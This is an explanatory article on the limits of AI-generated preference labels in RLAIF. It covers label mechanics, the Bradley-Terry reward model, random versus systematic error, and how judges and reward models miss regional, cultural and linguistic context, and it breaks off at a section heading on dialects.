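# The limits of AI preference labels: missing cultural context, biases of the feedback model, and failures no written principle covers

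## How a model produces preference labels and how label errors spread

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Chatbot developers collect many of these labels because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a rule for good ones. They use the labels to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then adjust a language model by trial and error until its answers score higher. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the labels, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a language model does.

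The feedback model supplies the labels, and the trained model is the one whose behaviour changes. Developers often give the feedback model a constitution, which is a set of written principles on what makes an answer better. Researchers call any language model that compares or scores answers a "judge", whether they use its verdicts for training or only for testing.

AI labels are cheap and fast to produce, but they come from a single model that is given a prompt, two answers and little else. The model may lack a regional or social fact that the right choice depends on, or it may be biased toward certain styles or values. The written principles may conflict, fail to settle the case, or omit a problem their writers did not foresee. The harm from a wrong label depends on how training uses it.

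### One label, step by step

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced RLAIF in *Constitutional AI* (2022) to train a harmless assistant without any human labels about harm.

1. Take a prompt that tries to draw out a harmful answer, and sample two answers to it from the model that is about to undergo training.
2. Draw one principle at random from a list of 16. One of them asks which answer is less harmful and tells the feedback model to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say.
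3. Put the conversation, the principle and the two answers, marked (A) and (B), into a template that ends with "The answer is:". A few worked examples go in front.
4. Read off the probability that the feedback model gives to "(A)" and to "(B)" as the next piece of text.
5. Divide each probability by the sum of the two.

Suppose the feedback model assigns a probability of 0.45 to "(A)" and 0.15 to "(B)", with the rest spread over other continuations. Dividing each by their sum, 0.60, gives a label of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. This is a soft label because it keeps the model's degree of confidence, whereas a hard label would record only that A had the higher probability.

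Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones. They suspected this was because the feedback model's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that about 75% of the answers it gave a 75% probability were the better ones. The probabilities were poorly calibrated when the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, because the reasoning usually stated which answer was better, and the probabilities that followed were then close to 0% or 100%. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped these labels to between 40% and 60%. Without the clamp, the trained model learned to give more extreme responses.

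Even the original RLAIF experiment mixed AI and human labels, with 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness and 135,296 human labels for helpfulness in the full dataset. Crowdworkers judged the resulting models more harmless than models trained on human harm labels, though too much training made the answers harsh and formulaic.

### What the reward model learns

A reward model has to turn many separate verdicts into one scale. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, and Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as the canonical starting point. Each answer has a hidden score $r$, and the chance that answer $i$ beats answer $j$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

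$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

Training runs the formula backwards. The reward model starts with arbitrary scores, and an optimiser changes them until the formula's probabilities match the labels as well as possible. If $q$ is the soft label for the first answer and $\Delta$ is the score gap, the quantity to minimise for that pair is

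$$-\,q \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; (1-q)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr)$$

which is smallest when $\Delta = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. A label of 0.75 asks for a gap of about 1.1. A label clamped at 0.6 asks for 0.4. A hard label of 1 has no such resting point: the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so a confident mistake pulls harder than a hesitant one.

Only the difference between the answers' scores affects the label, so a feedback model that overrated every answer by the same amount would still produce the same labels. Scoring errors matter when they favour one answer over the other.

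### Scoring without a reward model, and what laboratories do now

Training can also skip the reward model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) had a feedback model rate each answer from 1 to 10 during training. They averaged the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the feedback model gave each one, and rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1. This avoids a known problem with reward models, which learn from the answers of an early version of the model being trained and go out of date as that model changes. On summarisation, human raters preferred the summaries produced with direct scoring to those produced with a reward model in 60% of comparisons, with a feedback model of the same size in both. The drawback is that any oddities in the feedback model's ratings go straight into the reward, with no dataset of labels to inspect first.

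In the same paper, Lee and colleagues made the comparison that gave RLAIF much of its reputation. They trained one model on human labels (RLHF) and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google model of the time (RLAIF), and human raters compared the results. When comparing summaries with those from a baseline that had neither kind of training, raters preferred the RLAIF model's 71% of the time and the RLHF model's 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between RLAIF and RLHF was statistically significant. RLAIF did better on harmlessness, with 88% of its answers rated harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline.

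These are averages, which can hide a narrow fault. If two models were equally good except that one always gave the worse answer on one prompt in fifty, that model's win rate would fall only from 50% to 49%. Lee and colleagues collected about 2,000 rating instances across all their tasks, too few to tell a one-point drop from chance.

Lambert writes in the online edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that feedback models now usually explain their reasoning before selecting an answer, whereas earlier ones only supplied two probabilities. He puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at a dollar or more, and that of an AI label at less than a cent. But the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and some published recipes, including several from NVIDIA, combine human and AI labels.

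The other large change is the use of rubrics, which are checklists for a single prompt. If the prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit, one item is that the answer lists exactly five, and another is that each comes from a different culture and period. A judge rates the answer on each item, and the score is a weighted average of the ratings. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) applies this method to long research reports.

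AI preference labels are in use at the frontier, but outsiders cannot tell how much of a current model's behaviour they account for. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it wrote that Claude uses the document to construct training data, including "rankings of possible responses". In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Anthropic reported that the vast majority of its alignment training at the time of Claude 4 was standard chat-based RLHF, and that it now also trains on documents about the constitution and on a more diverse set of environments. Anthropic's public summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from September 2026, gives the aim of this stage of training as behaviour in line with the constitution but does not name a labelling method (Anthropic, 2026).

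### Random and systematic error

Suppose that 70% of people would choose answer A over answer B, and that a labeller flips one label in ten at random. The observed share for A is then

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

A still ranks higher, but its Bradley-Terry score lead shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66. Random flips at any rate below 50% preserve this order, given enough labels to show that A's observed share is above one half.

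Researchers have long allowed for this kind of error. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues, is the basis for much of RLHF. It fitted its reward model on the assumption that a person answers uniformly at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers would be right by chance, so this amounts to assuming that 5% of labels are flipped.

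A second labeller could also get 90% of labels right but reverse every preference on one kind of prompt that makes up a tenth of the total.

| | Labels that match people's preferences | Observed share for A, ordinary prompts | Observed share for A, affected prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flips 10% of labels at random | 90% | 66% | 66% |
| Reverses every label on a tenth of prompts | 90% | 70% | 30% |

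The second labeller is slightly better than the first on most prompts but ranks the responses in the wrong order on the rest. More labels make this worse in one respect. With 100 labels on the affected prompts, the 95% margin of error around 30% is about nine percentage points either way. With 10,000, it is less than one point, so the reward model is trained on overwhelming evidence for the wrong order. This is a systematic error, meaning that it recurs in the same direction for the same kind of case, so more labels cannot average it out.

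*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the same distinction for human labellers. It proposes, as an untested hypothesis, that stressful working conditions shift raters' judgements in a common direction, and points out that such a shift would remain after their labels were aggregated, even if the raters worked independently. Shared errors also reduce the number of independent observations in a dataset. A feedback model is an extreme case, since 182,831 labels from one model are in this respect closer to the opinion of one rater than to that of a crowd. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias.

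Some systematic errors are easy to correct once they are known. Lee and colleagues showed their feedback models each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed. The largest model picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first position, and the smallest did so in 56%, nearly always the second. Averaging the two runs evens out the advantage of position. Similarly, drawing from 16 principles evens out quirks in the wording of any one principle, and Bai and colleagues found that it made the reward model notably more robust. Neither method corrects an error that depends on the content of the answers and that the feedback model makes under every principle and in either order.

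Experiments with deliberately damaged labels mostly support the arithmetic. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 0.843 to 0.804. When the rating scale was shifted systematically instead, accuracy ranged from 0.808 to 0.846. The paper calls these results stable, though the lowest is close to the 0.804 from random labels.

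In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the winner and loser in some pairs from a public set of human preference labels. Swapping 10% of pairs at random lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But when Wu swapped the 30% of pairs on which the two answers were closest, the signal nearly vanished. The smaller of two reward models reversed its preference on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the clearest pairs instead. Close pairs occur in every subject, so the experiment does not directly test a judge that fails on one topic. But it does show that the overall rate of wrong labels is a poor guide to their effect unless one also knows which pairs are mislabeled.

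Real label noise clusters on some prompts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement than others, so a single noise rate misdescribes the whole dataset. *CleanRM* (2026) works out a consequence for simpler feedback, a single like or dislike per answer. When a sample's label has a high chance of being flipped, the corrupted part of the signal dominates the training update, and the reward model memorises the wrong feedback.

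Mistakes in the software around the judge are also systematic errors. UltraFeedback, a widely used public set of AI preference labels, had a scoring bug. Wu reports that correcting the ratings changed the winner in nearly half of the examples, and that the bug was found only through manual inspection, months after release.

### Label, reward model, trained model

A weakness can show up at three levels, and evidence at one is weak evidence about the next.

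A researcher can test the labels directly by giving a judge model pairs of answers and comparing its choices with a reference, such as the choices of people from the relevant country. This test takes the fewest resources and is by far the most common, partly because so many judge models are used for evaluation. Anthropic, for instance, has one Claude model grade another's answers to 1,350 pairs of political requests. A slant in that grader would distort the published score, but it would change the graded model's behaviour only if the same verdicts were also used in training.

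Researchers can train a reward model on the labels and examine its scores to see how label errors affect it. An error may fade in training if it was random, or it may persist, and new errors can also appear. In Wu's experiment, a reward model trained on labels with half the pairs swapped, which made them pure noise, still tended to score longer answers higher. The correlation between score and length was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean labels.

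The last level is the behaviour of the trained model, which is what users see. Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring answers, so it can find the ones that the reward model wrongly scores highly, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that this stage amplifies errors. Instead of reinforcement learning, Wu tested a method that takes less compute, generating up to 64 answers per prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. When half the labels were swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random picks, but the damaged reward model's scores rose steadily with the number of candidates, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were improving. Wu judged quality with another reward model, trained on clean labels, and did not train any model on the scores, so the test does not directly measure the behaviour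 of a trained model.

An improvement at one stage of training can come with a decline at the next. Lee and colleagues prompted the feedback model in two ways to produce two sets of summarisation labels. The set that agreed slightly more with people (78.0% against 76.1%) produced the less accurate reward model, which matched held-out human preferences 74.2% of the time, against 77.9% for the other. After reinforcement learning, people preferred the summaries from the model trained with the less accurate reward model.

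## Regional and cultural context missing from the labels

Which of two answers is better can depend on where the user lives. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of convenience-store food, which people in the United States associate with low quality and people in mainland China associate with fresh, reliable meals. Suppose a user asks whether to serve it to a guest, and one answer recommends it while the other suggests cooking instead. The better answer depends on the country, which may not appear in the conversation.

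Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call a fact like this hidden context, meaning that it affects the labeller's choice but the reward model never receives it as an input. Their other examples include the labeller's identity, the goal the labeller had in mind and even the day of the week. With human labellers, the context affects the label but is lost when the developer pools the data. If a labeller in Shanghai picks one answer and a labeller in Chicago picks the other, the reward model gets two conflicting labels with no record of where they came from. With a feedback model, the context can be missing before the label is made, because the user's country cannot affect the label if nothing in the prompt reveals it.

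### What pooling does to a regional minority

Suppose 80% of users prefer answer 1 and 20%, all from one region, prefer answer 2. Human labellers drawn evenly from these users will choose answer 1 in 80% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model the gap between the two scores must then satisfy $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.8$, so

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

The reward model applies this advantage to every user, including those in the region where everyone would choose answer 2. Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of 1.39 more precise. If the prompts had named the user's region, the reward model could have learned two gaps with opposite signs from the same labels.

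If a single feedback model replaces the labellers and always picks answer 1, the observed share for that answer is 100%, and the dataset doesn't show that a fifth of users disagree. A soft label of 0.8 for answer 1 could preserve the split if it represented the share of people who would choose that answer, but it normally represents the model's confidence in its own verdict.

Losing this disagreement matters because developers can use it to find hidden context. In the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, the reward model gives each answer a spread of possible scores instead of a single number. They then calculate how much of the variation in scores the answers explain, on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested this on a public dataset in which half the labels record which answer is more helpful and half record which is more harmless, without telling the reward model which was which.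 The figure was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the mixture, so the method detected the clash between the two standards. Mixing human labels from two regions should lower the figure in a similar way, but labels from one judge that applies a single region's standard everywhere would not.

When there are more than two possible answers, pooled human labels can favour a compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model, given unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn pairs, ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer is preferred to each alternative. Suppose 60% of users rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40%, in another region, rank them B, C, A. The model ranks B first, with an average of 70% to A's 60%, although most users prefer A.

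| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most users prefer A, but B gets the highest reward because nobody ranks B last. A single judge who shared the majority's tastes would rank A first.

Pooling human labels does not guarantee a good result either. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. If 80% of those customers come from high-income families, most will prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot then stops mentioning it, which spares the majority a small annoyance but deprives the minority of much more valuable information. A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much, and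 the researchers prove that in general no method can recover the average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

### Three faults that need different repairs

A judge can get the convenience-store question wrong because the prompt omits the user's country, in which case adding it might be enough. If the prompt includes the country, the judge may still lack information about how people there regard the shops, which has to come from training or a reference text. Even with both, it may rank the answers as people in another country would. More facts do not help then, and the developer has to change the standard the judge applies.

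Models that write answers can fail culturally because they lack knowledge or because they apply the wrong standard. Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, collected 1,623 Arabic prompts on subjects such as religion, family and gender roles. Native speakers from five Arab countries rated six models' answers for cultural appropriateness from 1 to 5 and explained each rating in writing. Google's Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.84 and Fanar 2.0, a model built for Arabic speakers, averaged 3.83, but they lost points for different reasons. Raters cited a secular or Western framing in 28% of Gemini's low ratings and errors of fact or scripture in 6%. For Fanar, the figures were 6% and 29%.

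The two problems also have different remedies. Altinisik and colleagues trained a scoring model on the human ratings and used it to test changes in the prompt. Adding an instruction to answer in line with Arab cultural norms raised Gemini's score from 3.92 to 4.57 and that of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 3.62 to 4.15, but GPT-5's score on questions about vice and prohibited conduct fell from 3.60 to 3.31. Factual grounding seems to depend more on model size and training data. Within the Qwen3.5 family, scores rose from 1.98 for the smallest model to 3.77 for the 27-billion-parameter model, though Altinisik and colleagues think better instruction-following accounts for part of that rise.

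These tests measure how well models answer questions, and judging answers could be easier or harder. It could be easier because a judge need only recognise the better of two answers, but it could be harder because the instruction that improved Gemini depends on someone knowing that the user wants an answer based on Arab norms, and that information is missing when the context is hidden.

### Harm that only some readers recognise

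Safety labels depend on local knowledge too. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, paid native speakers of eight languages to write prompts that might draw out harmful answers, and to mark the harm in each as global or local. People everywhere recognise global harm, such as a question about how to die by swallowing detergent pods. Recognising local harm takes knowledge of a culture or its history. One Filipino prompt asks, "Why shouldn't the Badjao be educated?" The Badjao are an indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left out, so a model that accepts the question's premise would be justifying a real exclusion. Prompts marked as local harm made up 34% of the 7,419, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

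Aakanksha and colleagues then trained a model on preference labels from GPT-4, which chose one answer from each pair. To check GPT-4, they had it mark individual answers in six languages as harmful or not and compared the results with native speakers' judgments.

| Answers from | Harmful according to GPT-4 | Harmful according to native speakers | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model before safety training | 30.8% | 56.7% | 66.8% |
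| The model after preference training | 14.4% | 30.5% | 79.7% |

The paper calls this a high level of agreement, but most of the disagreements run in one direction. If the percentages in the first row describe the same answers, in about 30% of all cases GPT-4 passed an answer that native speakers called harmful, and in only about 4% it flagged one that they had passed. It missed about half of the answers they considered harmful. This error is systematic, but the table does not show that missing local knowledge caused it. Aakanksha and colleagues do not split the human comparison into global and local harm, and GPT-4 may simply have a higher threshold for harm everywhere. A threshold that was equally high for both answers in a pair would do little damage to preference labels.

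The training reduced harmful answers by 46% by the native speakers' count and 53% by GPT-4's. Local prompts were especially useful. According to GPT-4, preference training cut local harm by 71% and global harm by 78% when the safety data contained only local-harm prompts, compared with 59% and 66% when it contained only global-harm prompts. Covering local harm therefore did not mean giving up protection against global harm, although in French, local harm increased after training on both kinds of prompts.

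### Judges compared across languages

Language is an imperfect stand-in for region, but researchers can easily vary it while keeping everything else the same. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges a right and a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and asked which was better. They used the same 14,042 questions in English and 14 professional translations, and showed each pair in both orders. Accuracy was highest in European languages, lower in Asian ones and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of the judges did little better than chance. The amount of training text in a language cannot fully explain these differences, since the judges did better in Italian than in Japanese or Chinese, which both have more text online.

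The gap between languages was widest in subjects such as psychology, business and economics and narrowest in mathematics and engineering. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the social and cultural content of the questions. That may be right, but all the questions were translated from an English test, so an economics question in Yoruba does not test knowledge of life in Nigeria. The experiment shows that a judge can recognise a correct answer in one language and miss it in another. Such a judge's labels would be close to random in Yoruba, which is less harmful than if they were reversed.

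A more systematic error appeared when the two answers were in different languages. When the question was in English, most judges tended to choose the English answer whether or not it was correct. When the question was in the other language, Aya-Expanse-32B still almost always chose the English answer, while M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained as a multilingual judge, almost always chose the answer in the language of the question. A developer who used Aya-Expanse-32B to label answers for a bilingual community would train their own model to reply in English.

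Those questions had correct answers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) asks six LLM judges, including Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5, a less definite question about whether an answer takes account of the cultural cues in the prompt. The judges assessed GPT-4o-Mini's answers to 300 requests for advice or decisions in regulated fields such as finance, and to 56 prompts about violence and other overt harms. They received each answer in English and five translations, and gave a yes or no on cultural sensitivity and five other criteria.

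The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the violence prompts, alpha for cultural sensitivity was between −0.04 and 0.03 in every language, compared with about 0.9 for whether the model had refused the request. On the advice prompts, alpha for cultural sensitivity was slightly higher, at 0.19 in English and 0.10 in Telugu. It was still low even though the judges' verdicts matched at least 85% of the time, because the judges nearly always gave every answer the same verdict. GPT-4o-Mini gave the same verdict to every advice answer in all six languages, and such a judge would produce only ties on this criterion.

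Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human ratings for comparison, so their study cannot show which judge was right or whether people would have agreed any better. The near-chance result also comes from a set in which most answers were refusals or standard disclaimers, and it is hard to say what makes a refusal culturally sensitive. The researchers found from Gemini's explanations that it sometimes took the criterion to mean mentioning cultural details and sometimes to mean avoiding stereotypes, so the vague question may be part of the problem. A constitution that only tells a feedback model to prefer the more culturally sensitive answer would be just as vague, and the labels would depend heavily on which model the developer used.

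Clear definitions seem to help AI judges agree with human annotators. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) used GPT-4o to classify models' answers as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. The prompts covered caste, religion, politics and other sensitive subjects in 12 South Asian languages. Eighteen bilingual annotators then classified 3,000 of the answers, following guidelines that closely matched GPT-4o's instructions. GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.64, almost as high as the annotators' agreement with one another (0.67).

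This is good evidence that AI judges can be useful outside English. It is limited evidence about preference labels, because a quarter of the prompts were harmless controls and a safe answer can still be the worse of two. The people and the model also had the same written definitions, which helps if those definitions capture what local people care about.

### Judges told whose taste to apply

Lee, Sharma and colleagues designed their test so that two groups of human raters would disagree. It has 626 generated images of food, clothing and buildings, half American and half Chinese in character, each with a question about how appealing or appropriate the subject is. Five American and five Chinese raters scored every item from 1 to 5. Raters agreed well within each group, but the correlation between the two groups' average scores was −0.12. Both groups could tell which culture an image came from,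 so their disagreement was about taste.

Six AI judges from American and Chinese developers, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, then rated the same items. Their ratings differed from the American raters' by 1.37 points on average and from the Chinese raters' by 1.03. The difference came from the Chinese images, where the judges were 1.83 points away from the American raters and 0.94 from the Chinese raters. The developer's country mattered little, and even the American models were closer to the Chinese raters on these images.

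The AI judges' ratings were closer to those of the Chinese raters than the American raters, the opposite of the Western bias most researchers expect. This is probably because the judges are lenient. Only 6% to 16% of their ratings were a 1 or a 2. The Chinese raters were usually the more lenient group on the disputed items in this set, so lenient judges matched them more closely. Lee, Sharma and colleagues warn that the direction of the tilt therefore depends on the choice of items. Leniency can still damage preference labels. If American raters would give one answer a 1 and another a 3, a judge that never scores below 3 will score them equally.

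Prompting did little to correct the judges' tilt toward the Chinese raters' views of Chinese images. On a scale from −1 for the Chinese raters' average to +1 for the American raters' average, the judges' ratings of these images stood at −0.35. Instructing the judges to rate like an American raised this only to −0.20, and just one of the six crossed the midpoint. Showing them five example ratings from one of the two groups moved the figure closer to the Chinese average, to between −0.40 and −0.44, and it hardly mattered which group the examples came from.

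The judges' instructions specified whose taste to apply, so a missing location cannot explain the result. Either the judges lacked information about what Americans would dislike or they had it and did not use it, and the experiment cannot show which. It covers only two countries, with five raters for each, and rating images may differ from comparing texts. A smaller trial with real photographs found a weaker version of the same pattern.

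### From judges to reward models

Early tests of reward models outside English had little to do with culture. M-RewardBench, a 2024 translation of the standard English test, RewardBench, showed that many reward models are much less accurate in other languages. But a translated question about code or arithmetic has the same answer in every culture.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a test built from 8,576 prompts about 10 cultures. It covers everyday knowledge, values, safety and language, including idioms. A strong language model wrote the correct answer to each prompt using a reference text about the relevant culture. Other models wrote the wrong answers using reference texts about a different culture. The reward model or judge has to pick the correct answer out of four, so guessing would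 score 25%.

Qwen3-235B, a language model acting as a judge, scored highest at 76.5%, and such judges took seven of the top ten places. The best conventional reward model scored 73.0%. Safety was the easiest of the four subjects. Values were the hardest, and accuracy on them varied most between cultures. Qwen3-235B scored 83.4% on the German prompts, 81.4% on the Chinese and 71.5% on the English, so accuracy was not consistently higher for Western cultures. The prompts differ between cultures, so some of that variation may reflect harder questions.

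Zhang and colleagues also tested which features of an answer affect its score. They took 100 examples each for the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish cultures and edited the answers in several ways. One edit changed only the cultural content. The others removed the name of the culture, switched the language or rephrased the sentences, none of which should matter much. The best models' scores changed most when the cultural content changed. The weaker models' scores changed more with the superficial edits, so an answer could gain reward from them by naming the right country, even if it got the country's customs wrong.

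A reward model's CARB score predicts how well a language model trained with it will answer cultural questions. Zhang and colleagues used 17 reward models to train copies of the same 8-billion-parameter language model, then tested the copies on three sets of questions about regional knowledge and culture. CARB accuracy explained more than 60% of the variation in their performance, while accuracy on M-RewardBench, a translated general test, explained less than 10%. GPT-4o graded two of the three tests, and it may share some of the reward models' blind spots. Even so, a developer who chose a reward model by its M-RewardBench score would learn little about its effect on cultural questions.

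In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) wrote social situations that depend on an unstated local custom and had language models respond. They then used a reward model to pick the best of 16 responses, the same procedure Wu used for damaged labels. On an outside benchmark, CultureForest, picking a response at random gave an average score of 56.9. All seven general-purpose reward models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, did worse, with scores between 54.5 and 56.2. Each also did worse with 16 responses to choose from than with eight. The losses are small, but a reward model that only lacked information about local customs should do about as well as chance, so these seem to have favoured some other quality that goes with slightly less appropriate behaviour.

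On NormCompass, the paper's own benchmark, most of the same reward models did better than chance. The two benchmarks use different scoring methods, and their results differ even more after training.

### What culture-specific training can repair

Yuan and colleagues trained a reward model, also called CRISP, to correct this. They collected 1,636 norms from existing datasets, turned them into situations from 19 cultures and had an AI evaluator score candidate responses. The results are still AI preference labels, but on NormCompass the evaluator is given the relevant norm while it scores. With the norm provided, its agreement with human raters was 0.73, about the same as the raters' agreement with one another (0.70). The 4-billion-parameter version of CRISP scored 60.2 in the best-of-16 test on CultureForest, ahead of general-purpose reward models many times its size.

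They then used different reward models to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model. CulShield, the third benchmark in the table, measures coverage of cultural knowledge.

| Reward model used in training | NormCompass (1 to 5) | CultureForest | CulShield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.27 | 56.2 | 73.1 |
| Skywork, a general-purpose model | 3.52 | 24.0 | 76.7 |
| CRISP | 3.69 | 57.6 | 80.2 |

After training with the general-purpose reward model, the CultureForest score collapsed even though the score for knowledge went up. A loss of cultural knowledge is therefore a less likely explanation than a change in the style or content of the responses that CultureForest's scoring heavily penalises. The same reward model also roughly halved the CultureForest score of the larger Qwen3-8B. CRISP avoided the collapse in every case, although it raised Qwen3-8B's score on that benchmark by only 0.01 points.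 The safest conclusion is that a general-purpose reward can do serious damage that shows up on only one of three cultural benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues trained the judge to write down criteria suited to the culture before it chooses an answer. They rewarded it for choosing correctly and for writing criteria that make the correct choice more likely. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, this raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's score from 62.6% to 78.8% and a 32-billion-parameter judge's from 71.4% to 84.3%. The larger judge also improved on M-RewardBench, from 86.0% to 89.5%, so the cultural training did not reduce its general ability.

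Most of the improvement seems to come from the training data. When Zhang and colleagues retrained a rival reasoning judge of the same size with a comparable setup, its CARB score rose from 54.6% to 75.5%, only about three points below their own judge's score. The training set included CARE, a collection of preferences on cultural questions, and pairs the team put together. This is encouraging because developers can collect more data, but the gains may not extend to cultures the data doesn't cover. CARB covers 10 cultures and CRISP covers 19, and both depend on someone having already written down the relevant customs.

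These results show that missing knowledge can largely be corrected for customs that have a written description and a correct answer. They are weaker evidence about clashes of taste or values. A judge that scores 84% has learned to recognise which answer fits a named culture, but a live conversation may not name one, and the score doesn't show which standard the judge would apply by default.

### Are these measurements stable?

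Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the cultural leanings researchers attribute to language models are often products of how the models are tested. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for the text of an option instead of its number, often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

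Another experiment by Khan and colleagues comes close to preference labelling. GPT-4o rewrote job-application letters in pairs that differed in one cultural value, such as an individualist or a collectivist tone, and the models rated them. The researchers then changed one feature of the test at a time. They had the model compare the letters or score each separately, explain its reasoning or not, use a longer or shorter scale, and play a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Each change shifted preferences by a statistically significant amount on at least three of the six cultural values tested.

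They also found that models are hard to steer. When they told a model to answer as people in a given country would, its answers differed from real people's answers about six times as much as people in different countries differed from each other. An automatically optimised prompt with worked examples reduced this to about twice as much. In a separate test, GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries above others when it had to choose. When it was allowed to express no preference, it did so every time.

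Because of this objection, one questionnaire cannot show that a model simply has American or Chinese values. The objection also counts against the cultural-sensitivity criterion that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested, since different judges gave unrelated verdicts on the same question. Khan and colleagues do not conclude that all such evaluation is invalid, and they accept that cultural preferences may be stable in particular settings. The models they tested are also about two years old.

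But instability is much less reassuring when the output is a training label. A researcher who finds that a preference depends on the wording can discard the finding. A developer runs one template over hundreds of thousands of pairs, so any bias from the template recurs across them and becomes a systematic error, even if a different template would have biased the labels the other way. Forcing a choice has the same effect. The standard labelling template offers only (A) and (B), so a judge with no real preference still leans one way, unless the developer keeps soft labels and the judge's probabilities stay near one half. Varying the template across the dataset, as Bai and colleagues varied the principles, should turn some of this error into random noise.

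Several results withstand the objection. Zhou and colleagues used questions with known answers and showed the pairs in both orders. The bias that Lee, Sharma and colleagues measured persisted across ten prompts, two languages and four sets of examples, although its direction may be specific to their images. The link between CARB scores and trained models' performance depends only on how a reward model's scores affect training, not on whether the reward model consistently favours any culture. Claims about which culture a judge favours in general are the weakest.

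Even a judge that knew the user's country and its customs would face disagreement among the people who live there. Altinisik and colleagues examined the 50 answers on which their Arabic-speaking raters differed most. Each answer had received ratings of both 1 and 5, and raters on both sides almost always gave a coherent reason. They disagreed most often about whether a good answer should take an explicit Arab-Islamic position or present several views even-handedly.

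## Dialects, communities and reclaimed words

Two people in the same town can mean opposite things by the same sentence. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to shorten a birthday message that greets the recipient with an anti-gay slur. Some gay people use the word affectionately among themselves, so if the sender and recipient are gay friends, the chatbot should probably just shorten the message. It should decline if the sender is a classmate who bullies the recipient. The prompt is identical in both cases, and adding the user's country or language would not distinguish them.

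The slur is a reclaimed word, a term of abuse that its targets have adopted to express pride or solidarity. Dialect is an easier case because a question usually means the same thing in two dialects, so a fair labeller should prefer the same answer in both. Researchers can test a labeller by rewriting a text in another dialect and checking whether the text's score changes.

### Reward models and African American Language

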